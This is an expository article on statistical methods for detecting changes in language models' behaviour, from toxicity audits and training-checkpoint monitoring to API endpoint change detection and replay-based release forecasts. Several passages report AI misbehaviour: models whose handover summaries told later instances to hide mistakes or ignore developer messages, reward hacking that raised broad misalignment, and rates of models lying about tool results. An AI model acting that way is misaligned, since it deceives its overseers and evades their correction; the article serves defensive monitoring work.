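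The researchers trained five more versions of Llama on harmless, ordinary tasks such as translation, mathematics and describing code. All five became more toxic, and the audit caught every one in all 24 repetitions at low tolerances. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic, exceeding even the "uncensored" model included for comparison. A developer who tested only the skills that the training was meant to improve would have missed the increase in toxicity. The audit caught it only because it was set up to score toxicity.

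### Choosing the tolerance

The audit measures distance in unintuitive units, so Richter and colleagues set ε by comparison with changes that a tester would accept. For a strict toxicity audit, they set ε to 0.0038, the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. They used the distance to the uncensored model, 0.076, as the upper end of the range.

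For translation, they used the distance that better prompting produced. Adding worked examples to Llama's prompts raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave ε = 0.0072. They then compared plainly prompted Llama with Aya, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and the audit raised the alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts. (Aya was the better translator. The audit detects improvements as readily as losses, and a person has to look at the scores to tell which it was.)

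The same method failed with larger models. Worked examples raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was 0.0604, more than eight times larger than for the smaller models. The larger Aya scored 0.123, over 50% above Llama without worked examples, yet the audit never raised an alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The audit was working as designed, since better prompting could produce a gap of about that size. But a tolerance based on a change of prompts or settings may hide the shifts that testers hope to find.

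Another difficulty is that the distance depends on how it is estimated. For two of the altered Llama checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as the network trained on more prompts, up to the full dataset. A tolerance of 0.0038 is therefore meaningful only for the same network and roughly the same amount of data. A limit in percentage points is easier to defend to a manager or regulator, even if it ignores the shape of the distribution.

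*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) later used the same kind of bet to try to catch services that secretly send some requests to a substitute model. In simulations with 30% of requests diverted, the betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was another size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was an unrelated model, with over 99% of cases detected. When only the temperature differed, the test raised an alarm within 200 queries in about 1% of runs, no better than chance.

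### Many metrics at once

A release test rarely has only one score. Suppose a developer tests 200 metrics at the 5% level and none of them has changed. On average, ten will still raise an alarm. If the metrics are independent, the chance of no alarms is about 1 in 28,000. Metrics scored on the same replies tend to move together, however. The average is still ten, but the alarms are less evenly spread across releases, so one release might have none and the next thirty.

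The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Take five metrics with these p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large if nothing had changed):

| Metric | p-value | Alarm at 0.05 | Alarm at 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.004 | yes | yes |
| Invented citations | 0.020 | yes | no |
| Toxicity | 0.030 | yes | no |
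| Reply length | 0.200 | no | no |
| Formatting errors | 0.700 | no | no |

The correction keeps the probability of any false alarm across all five metrics at or below 5%. It also makes the tests less sensitive, and the rise in invented citations may well have been real. With 200 metrics, the threshold for each falls to 0.00025, and the minimum detectable shift grows by about 60%. A developer can reduce this loss of sensitivity where it matters most by dividing the 5% unevenly, giving most of it to the few metrics that could block a release.

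In a betting audit, the correction raises the wealth that any one metric must reach to trigger an alarm from 1/α to k/α, where k is the number of metrics. With 200 metrics and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 4,000. If wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, the alarm comes in round 88 instead of round 32, so testing 200 metrics instead of one takes less than three times as many rounds.

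Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine two other ways to combine the evidence, which are to average the wealth of all the metrics or to multiply it. Both keep the threshold at 20. For five metrics, the rules can disagree:

| Wealth of the five metrics | Largest (alarm at 100) | Average (alarm at 20) | Product (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
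| 120, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 120, alarm | 24.5, alarm | 15, no alarm |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, no alarm | 2.2, no alarm | 36, alarm |

The first row is a large change in one behaviour, and the second is a slight change in nearly all of them. Multiplication detects the second kind much faster. Bharti and colleagues show that its expected stopping time falls roughly in proportion to the number of metrics that have shifted, while the Bonferroni rule's grows with the logarithm of k however many have shifted. But multiplication is valid only when the metrics are independent, and scores of the same replies usually are not. Averaging is valid either way, and it never raises the alarm later than the Bonferroni rule, since one metric at 100 is enough to bring the average of five to 20. However, an alarm from the average shows only that something among the five has changed, so the tester still has to find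 out what.

The audit by Richter and colleagues can also feed several scores into one network, with a single tolerance for all of them. Setting a different tolerance for each behaviour currently requires separate audits with a Bonferroni correction. This is awkward because few developers would accept as much drift in dangerous advice as in reply length.

### Frozen and rolling references

Once a candidate passes and becomes the current model, the next version needs a reference. This can be a rolling reference, which is always the immediate predecessor, or a frozen one, which stays the same from release to release.

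The rolling reference is convenient because the predecessor is still running and any difference comes from the latest update. But small losses can add up unnoticed. If five releases each lose one point and the tolerance against the predecessor is two points, every release passes, yet the fifth model is five points worse than the original. The third release would have failed against a frozen reference with the same tolerance.

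Frozen references also have drawbacks. After a year or two, the candidate differs from the reference in dozens of ways that the developer intended and approved, so the comparison always raises an alert. The old model may no longer be available to run. A developer who moves the frozen reference forward after an approved change should carry over the losses recorded so far, because otherwise each move resets the measured drift to zero.

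A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for quality control, catches slow drift with a rolling reference. Let d_t be the measured loss of release t against its predecessor. The tester keeps a running total

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + d_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0,

and raises the alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the loss per release that the tester wants to catch. It stops small random losses from piling up, and the max stops a good release from building up credit that would hide a later decline. With k = 0.5 and h = 2:

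| Release | Loss against predecessor | Loss against frozen reference | Cumulative sum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 (alarm) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 (alarm) |

The chart is slower than the frozen reference here, but it doesn't require access to the original model. It also works when the suite changes, as long as each pair of consecutive releases is tested on the same version. If every comparison uses fresh runs of both models and has a standard error of one point, the sum of five has a standard error of 2.2 points, so h would have to be well above 2 to avoid frequent false alarms. If the tester measures each release once and uses that result in both of its comparisons, the errors of the models in between cancel in the sum, leaving only those of the first and last models.

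Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, carry this idea over to the betting tests. A single bettor is badly placed to watch a model for months, since the wealth may have dwindled to 0.01 by the time something changes and must then grow 2,000-fold to reach 20. They therefore imagine a new bettor who joins with one unit at every step, in case the change happens then. Following the richest of these gives

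W_t = max(W_{t−1}, 1) × (1 + λ_t r_t),

which is a cumulative-sum chart on a logarithmic scale. Here λ_t is the share of the wealth at stake, and r_t compares the new output with a stored set of earlier ones:

r_t = f_t(new output) − average of f_t over the stored outputs.

The function f_t is the bettor's current guess about what has changed. It can come from a classifier or from a language model that proposes concepts in plain words, and it may adapt after every observation as long as it never learns from the stored set. The stored outputs are a fixed reference, so nobody has to keep the old model running. In tests on three real streams of text and images, including notes from software that writes up medical visits, monitors that adapted their guess found shifts sooner than fixed monitors with the same false alarm level. A stored set of 30 items was enough to keep false alarms under control,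 though 30 items would be too few to assess a failure that occurs once in 250 replies.

The guarantee is also weaker than for a single bettor, where a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Here, the same threshold guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 observations. A tester who wants an average wait of 10,000 has to set the threshold at 10,000. The detector that Zhou and colleagues analyse in most detail adds up all the bettors' wealth instead of following the richest, and has the same kind of guarantee. They designed it for streams of new data and explicitly did not address repeated use of one test set, so its performance on a fixed suite is an open question.

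A monitor that controls false alarms can still miss real failures. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers developers who release some changes on test scores alone and try others on live users first. In a simulation where the link between test scores and real outcomes broke at some point, a sequential monitor that checked predictions against the live trials detected the break in only 1.7% of runs.

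### Checkpoints during training

During training, a developer can compare checkpoints every few hours instead of waiting for a release, but more comparisons produce more false alarms. Testing 200 metrics on 50 checkpoints requires 10,000 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about 500 of these would be false alarms if nothing had changed.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes how the company watches its models during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI tracks how often its monitoring flags misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next, looking for new behaviours and the return of old ones. The results help it investigate what in the training caused a problem and decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company also keeps fixed test suites for failures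 it already knows about.

Flags have an advantage over a test suite because they come from whatever the model is doing, not from a list of prompts. This also makes them harder to compare. The flag rate can rise because the model got worse, because training moved on to tasks with stronger incentives to misbehave, or because someone improved the monitor. To tell these causes apart, a developer would have to run saved checkpoints on the same tasks under the same monitor, which is an ordinary behavioural baseline.

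Some models write summaries of their work so that a later instance can continue it, and instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used these summaries to tell later instances to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in that of GPT-6 Astra. An eightfold fall is too large to be sampling noise unless the samples were very small. It would be good evidence that Astra behaves better if both models had faced the same tasks and the same monitor, but the news report gives no sign that they did. The figure would also be lower if Astra hid its mistakes more skilfully.

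The same disclosures include a failure that no one had been tracking. An unreleased model of the Astra family wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its summaries, including one for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The incident took place on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August.

OpenAI has since relied more on such measurements to decide whether to proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call on developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Neither account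 specifies how large a shift would stop a run or what false alarm rate the company accepts, so outsiders can't judge how strict the rules are.

How often developers should test depends on whether behaviour changes gradually or in jumps. Anthropic describes a jump in *From shortcuts to sabotage*, an article on reward hacking (earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task). Anthropic reports that all its misalignment scores rose sharply when the model learned to reward hack, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in the other ways those scores measure (quoted in arngrimr's *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*). This is one company's account of one experiment, but it suggests that a well-timed test could link a broad change in behaviour to its cause.

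A rolling reference suits such jumps, since the whole change falls between two neighbouring checkpoints. Gradual change calls for the frozen reference, usually the model before this stage of training. If the final model has shifted, a developer can find where the change happened by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the right interval among 64. This works only if the behaviour stays changed once it has changed, which isn't always the case. In the experiments by Richter and colleagues, toxicity generally rose from one altered checkpoint to the next, but Mistral's did not follow this pattern.

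### Running fewer agent tasks

Testing each new version of an agent is expensive, because a full run of a software benchmark can use hundreds of millions of tokens and developers may change an agent's model, prompts or tools several times a week. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, lets users test on a random 50 or 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, but a random 50 may be unusually easy or hard.

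Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the tasks more carefully in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. They start from a recent full run of the agent and sort the tasks by outcome, so that the subset has the same mix of passes and failures as the whole. Then they take the agent's trajectories, the step-by-step logs of its actions, and delete phrases that reveal the result, such as "tests passed", and names that identify the project. A language model turns each cleaned log into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar logs close together. The method then picks the tasks nearest the centre of each outcome group.

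One study tested 76 ways of choosing benchmark subsets on 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs, measuring error as the gap between the success rate on the subset and on the full benchmark. The runs covered repeated runs of one agent, changes of model or settings, and changes of the whole agent framework. Grouping tasks by past outcome gave most of the improvement, cutting the median error by 31 to 51% compared with random choice. Picking the central tasks within these groups reduced the average error by a further 3 to 11%. Its main benefit was in the worst case, where its largest error was 38 to 46% lower than that of an unlucky random draw from the same groups. With a tenth of the tasks, the median error stayed below 5%, and token use for six runs fell from 3.44 billion to 345 million.

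An error of nearly 5% is fine for noticing that an update has broken the agent, but much too large for detecting a loss of one or two points. The subset also doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed for a precise comparison. If the success rate on 500 tasks varies by 1.5 points from run to run, the rate on 50 similar tasks varies by about 4.7. Averaging ten runs of the subset brings that back to 1.5, but requires as much testing as one run of all 500 tasks. The subset saves testing only when a developer can accept a less precise result, for example after each small change, with the full benchmark reserved for releases.

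Choosing central tasks also leaves out unusual cases, because the selected tasks are the ones on which the old agent behaved most typically. An unfamiliar failure may appear first in the cases left out.

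## Detecting any change in a model's outputs

The tests described so far all need a scorer, and nobody can list in advance every behaviour worth scoring. Researchers can instead keep the raw outputs, check whether these have changed in any way, and investigate only if they have.

A single comparison of two models' output distributions could in principle replace thousands of separate tests. A scorer uses only the prompt and the answer, so if both models give the same distribution of answers, every possible scorer, including those for failures nobody has thought of yet, will produce the same distribution of scores for both.

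The guarantee covers only the prompts the tester used, but changes in a model tend to affect its outputs on unrelated prompts too. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on programming examples, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their test could tell the fine-tuned model's continuations from the original's more than half the time. A tester may therefore detect a change without having a prompt about the behaviour that changed.

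### Comparing two samples of text

Gao and colleagues' test is for customers who use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts to a company's servers. The company can compress, fine-tune or replace the model, but customers see only the text it produces. The test compares a sample of answers from a trusted reference with a sample from the company's endpoint, the address where it serves the model.

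The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel. The kernel that worked best, k, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent answers from the reference, and y₁′ and y₂′ two from the candidate. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

MMD = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(y₁′, y₂′)] − 2 × E[k(y₁, y₁′)],

where E stands for the average. If the models are the same, answers are as similar between the samples as within them, and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the test averages the result over them.

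Suppose one prompt asks for a three-letter word, and each letter is a token. The reference answers "cat", "cat" and "cap", and the candidate answers "cot", "cot" and "cop".

| Pairs of answers | Matching letters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| Within the candidate | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |
| Between the two | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.56 |

The estimated MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.56 = 1.56. To find out whether that is large, the tester regroups the six answers into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. The real grouping and the same grouping with the two groups swapped both give 1.56. Eight of the others give 0.44 and ten give −0.67. The permutation p-value is the share of groupings with an MMD at least as large as the real one, here 2/20 or 0.10. With three answers from each model, the p-value cannot be lower than this, however different the models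 are. With four from each, it could be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

A stricter kernel would count only identical answers. With enough data it would detect any difference, but two long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample contains no matches to count. Counting matches by position avoids this problem but misses some differences. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe" and another answers "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe", each choosing between its two answers equally often. Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the MMD is zero although the answers have completely different meanings.

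The formula can also be applied to outputs other than text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools an agent chooses, using a kernel that equals 1 when two runs of the same task template lead to the same choice and 0 otherwise.

### How well the test works

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The altered models were compressed copies and copies with a watermark (a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later). The median power was 77.4%, but power varied a lot between models.

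| Model | Power against 4-bit copy | Power against 8-bit copy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma, a result of "no change" would be almost no evidence that the model was unchanged. The test was much better at detecting when one model had been replaced with another. It caught every such swap except those between close relatives in the Llama family, which it caught about three-quarters of the time.

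Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that served four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published, at two levels of numerical precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

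The method still works on much newer models, even with very short answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models favour some options even when choosing "at random". They put five such questions to 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and compared the frequency of each answer with stored frequencies. With 50 answers per question, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined most closely. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

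### Tracking log-probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to learn a model's probabilities. If the probability of a word falls from 50% to 49%, a tester who sees only the word needs about 39,000 answers from each model to detect the fall with 80% power. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model computed, for the most likely tokens. The same fall changes a token's log-probability from −0.69 to −0.71, so a single reply can show the difference.

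These values vary even on an unchanged model, because the rounding errors that make answers differ at temperature 0 depend on how busy the server is. Successive requests may also go to different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. Checking for an exact match would therefore raise constant false alarms.

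Their remedy is to compare the averages. They send the same prompt many times and request one token of output. For each token i in the returned lists, āᵢ is its average log-probability in the reference sample and āᵢ′ its average in the candidate sample. With n tokens, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|.

If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.74 and another's from −1.20 to −1.14, S is 0.05. A permutation test then measures how often shuffling the replies gives a value at least that large. Services return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so when a token is missing from a reply, the method assigns it the lowest value in that reply.

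Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change the test can detect. The benchmark makes 58 altered versions of a model by four methods: ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA (fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights), deleting weights, and adding random noise to weights. The smallest fine-tuning change is one training step on one conversation. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared three tests, using ten replies per prompt. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a test's statistic is higher for an altered model than for the original. Guessing would score 0.5.

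| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The claim that log-probability tracking costs a thousandth as much rests on costs calculated for a tester who sends each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. At that rate, a sample of ten replies takes ten hours to collect. Log-probability tracking had its greatest advantage on small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions worked reliably only when one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

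Chauvin and colleagues also claim that the test detects a single step of fine-tuning. This is true of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. But a single step of LoRA was hard to detect with any of the three tests, because it changed the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning did. The claim therefore doesn't cover LoRA, which companies often use to fine-tune models.

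The test had to be far less sensitive on live services, because an hourly test at the 5% level would produce over 400 false alarms a year for each unchanged endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when S exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, far more than one would expect from one small training step. Under this rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect the published weights. No company confirmed a specific change. Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

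### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Most services do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

The method relies on low temperature. A model gives each token a raw score z, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose two tokens are tied for the highest score and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to over 99.99%. If one token had been clearly ahead, the model would have given the same answer at these low temperatures before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues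 prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if there is a tie, and falls to zero if there isn't.

In the first stage, the tester searches for border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different answers. Exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision and server noise make them common enough to find. The tester then samples each border input 50 times and stores the results. In the second stage, the tester repeats the same prompts later and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

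The method uses five border inputs and averages the differences, because one input with three new samples would not be enough. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model returns the same token in all three samples a quarter of the time. On a wider version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers also adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

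Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

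The methods differ in the access they need:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | The text of many answers, and a reference sample from trusted weights or an earlier date |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token, which 23% of the working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned |
| Border inputs | The first visible token, control of the temperature, and at least one border input, found on 78% of 131 endpoints |

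Some other methods have further requirements. For example, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a trusted reference model, which limits it to models with published weights. All these methods depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. A provider that recognised the letter "x" as a monitoring query could keep answering it with the old model.

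### Alarms about harmless changes

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a stored set. In December 2025, the system raised an alarm about a model served by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. The paper reports this as a success. The alarm was correct, but it did not show whether the model had become worse in any way that mattered to Parasail's customers.

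The main objection to testing for any change at all is that a more sensitive test reacts more often to new hardware, new server software or a different rounding rule. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change to how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that changing an endpoint's settings could make their test reject it even when the model was the same, and the test can't distinguish a new setting from a new model. On one provider's endpoint, nearly every check by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm, so a customer there would soon stop reading the alarms.

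In their log-probability paper, Chauvin and colleagues reply that such a test should only trigger a fuller evaluation, because continuous benchmarking is expensive. They cite a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Given how often they observed changes, a customer who ran a full evaluation only after an alarm would run about one a year for each endpoint. The reply is convincing for endpoints that are usually stable, but it doesn't help with those whose outputs shift all the time.

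The customer also needs the old model's scores and outputs already on file, because the old model may be gone by the time of the alarm. If the new scores match the old ones, the customer knows that something changed outside what the suite measures, and can look for it with methods that describe differences between two sets of outputs.

### Silent updates and announced releases

These tests are most useful when nobody has announced a change. A customer may check a model for safety in January and still rely on the result in June, although the provider has since altered the model. Leshin and colleagues warn that "prior safety validation and guardrails may no longer apply". In their paper on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues list several such cases from 2025. Three times, rogue employees or a faulty update altered the hidden instructions for Grok on the platform X. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure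 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect, because most of the sample still comes from the normal model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an MMD test did no better than chance when a service sent 20% of requests to a substitute model. A test of this size might therefore have missed a fault like Anthropic's. Sampling more answers would help, as would combining the results of frequent checks over several days.

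These tests add very little when the two models are announced releases. The developer has trained a new model, so its outputs are certain to differ, and a tiny p-value only confirms that. The size of the difference isn't much of a guide to its importance either. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both endpoints solved almost no problems, because they failed in different ways.

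A tolerance like the one Richter and colleagues use would stop the test from flagging every release, but it is hard to say how much change in raw text is acceptable. A developer could still use the test after a release to check that the copy on its servers gives the same outputs as the copy its safety team evaluated.

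## Replaying real conversations through a new model

All of these methods require someone to choose the prompts. Kaplan wrote questions about oversight, for example, and Gao and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia. Researchers at OpenAI argue that the prompts should instead be a random sample of what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

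Prompts selected for difficulty can mislead about how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing on this set rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In actual ChatGPT conversations, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The set may have correctly measured how the models handle difficult requests, but most users don't send them.

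A random sample can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because a failure that happens in ordinary use will appear in the sample about as often as it does in that use. To find it, the tester needs enough conversations and a way to recognise misbehaviour in the replies. Real conversations also give the candidate model fewer clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all ordinary evaluations.

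### The five steps

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. The developer removes identifying details from recent conversations with the deployed model and picks user messages from them at random. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply to each prefix, in a harness as close as possible to the real product.
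3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developer adds anything important to its list of failure modes, fixes a scorer for each one, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast for the release.
5. After the release, the developer applies the same scorers to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

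In symbols, let Y be the deployed model, X the candidate and D_Y the distribution of prefixes from Y's conversations. For a failure c, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y) = the probability that scorer c flags X's reply to a prefix drawn from D_Y.

The rate that matters after release is r_c(X), the probability of a flag when X is in real use and the prefixes come from X's own conversations. The forecast can be wrong because the replayed prefixes differ from those in X's own conversations, or because the test environment differs from the product.

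Both models receive the same prefixes, but these bias the comparison because they contain Y's earlier replies and users' reactions to them. If Y made a mistake and the user complained, the candidate has to answer the complaint, even if it would never have made the mistake. The candidate's own bad habits can appear only in the one reply it writes to each prefix. Users also learn what a model can do and choose their requests accordingly, so a task that Y always failed may be missing from the sample.

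The mix of conversations changes over time too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' hidden instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations. This should improve the forecast, but it means that the suite stays fixed for only one comparison. To compare the models themselves, the developer has to run both on the same new prefixes.

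### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking also checked the final reply in each conversation for 20 types of failure, 11 involving prohibited content and nine involving deception or similar misconduct.

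Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved its software and registered a second set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Across the three releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically give a forecast of about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger, as these GPT-5.4 results show:

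| Failure (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Replies that misreported or invented tool results became three times as common, almost exactly as the replay predicted. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that is probably because some failures are always common and others always rare, a pattern the old model's rates would also show.

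A harder test is to compare the replay with a forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would be more accurate, but the GPT-5.4 results did not support it (p = 0.66). The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 failures. Eleven failures changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay was closer for eight of these. The researchers emphasise this result because large changes matter most. But selecting failures this way favours the replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them. The replay was closer for only three of the other nine, and a developer does not know beforehand which failure rates will change a lot.

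The replay compares more favourably with challenging prompts. Across the three releases, a prohibited-content rate changed by at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). The researchers predicted the direction by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so a constant bias in the replay would mostly cancel out.

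The whole difference comes from five cases. In two, both about violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. The other three were about extremism. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that topic, so the prompts gave no prediction, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. If small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The replay also estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates better than the challenging prompts did for six of nine failures (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

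To find the source of the errors, the team ran a null test, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the prefixes were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates beyond sampling noise had to come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect one, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed it.

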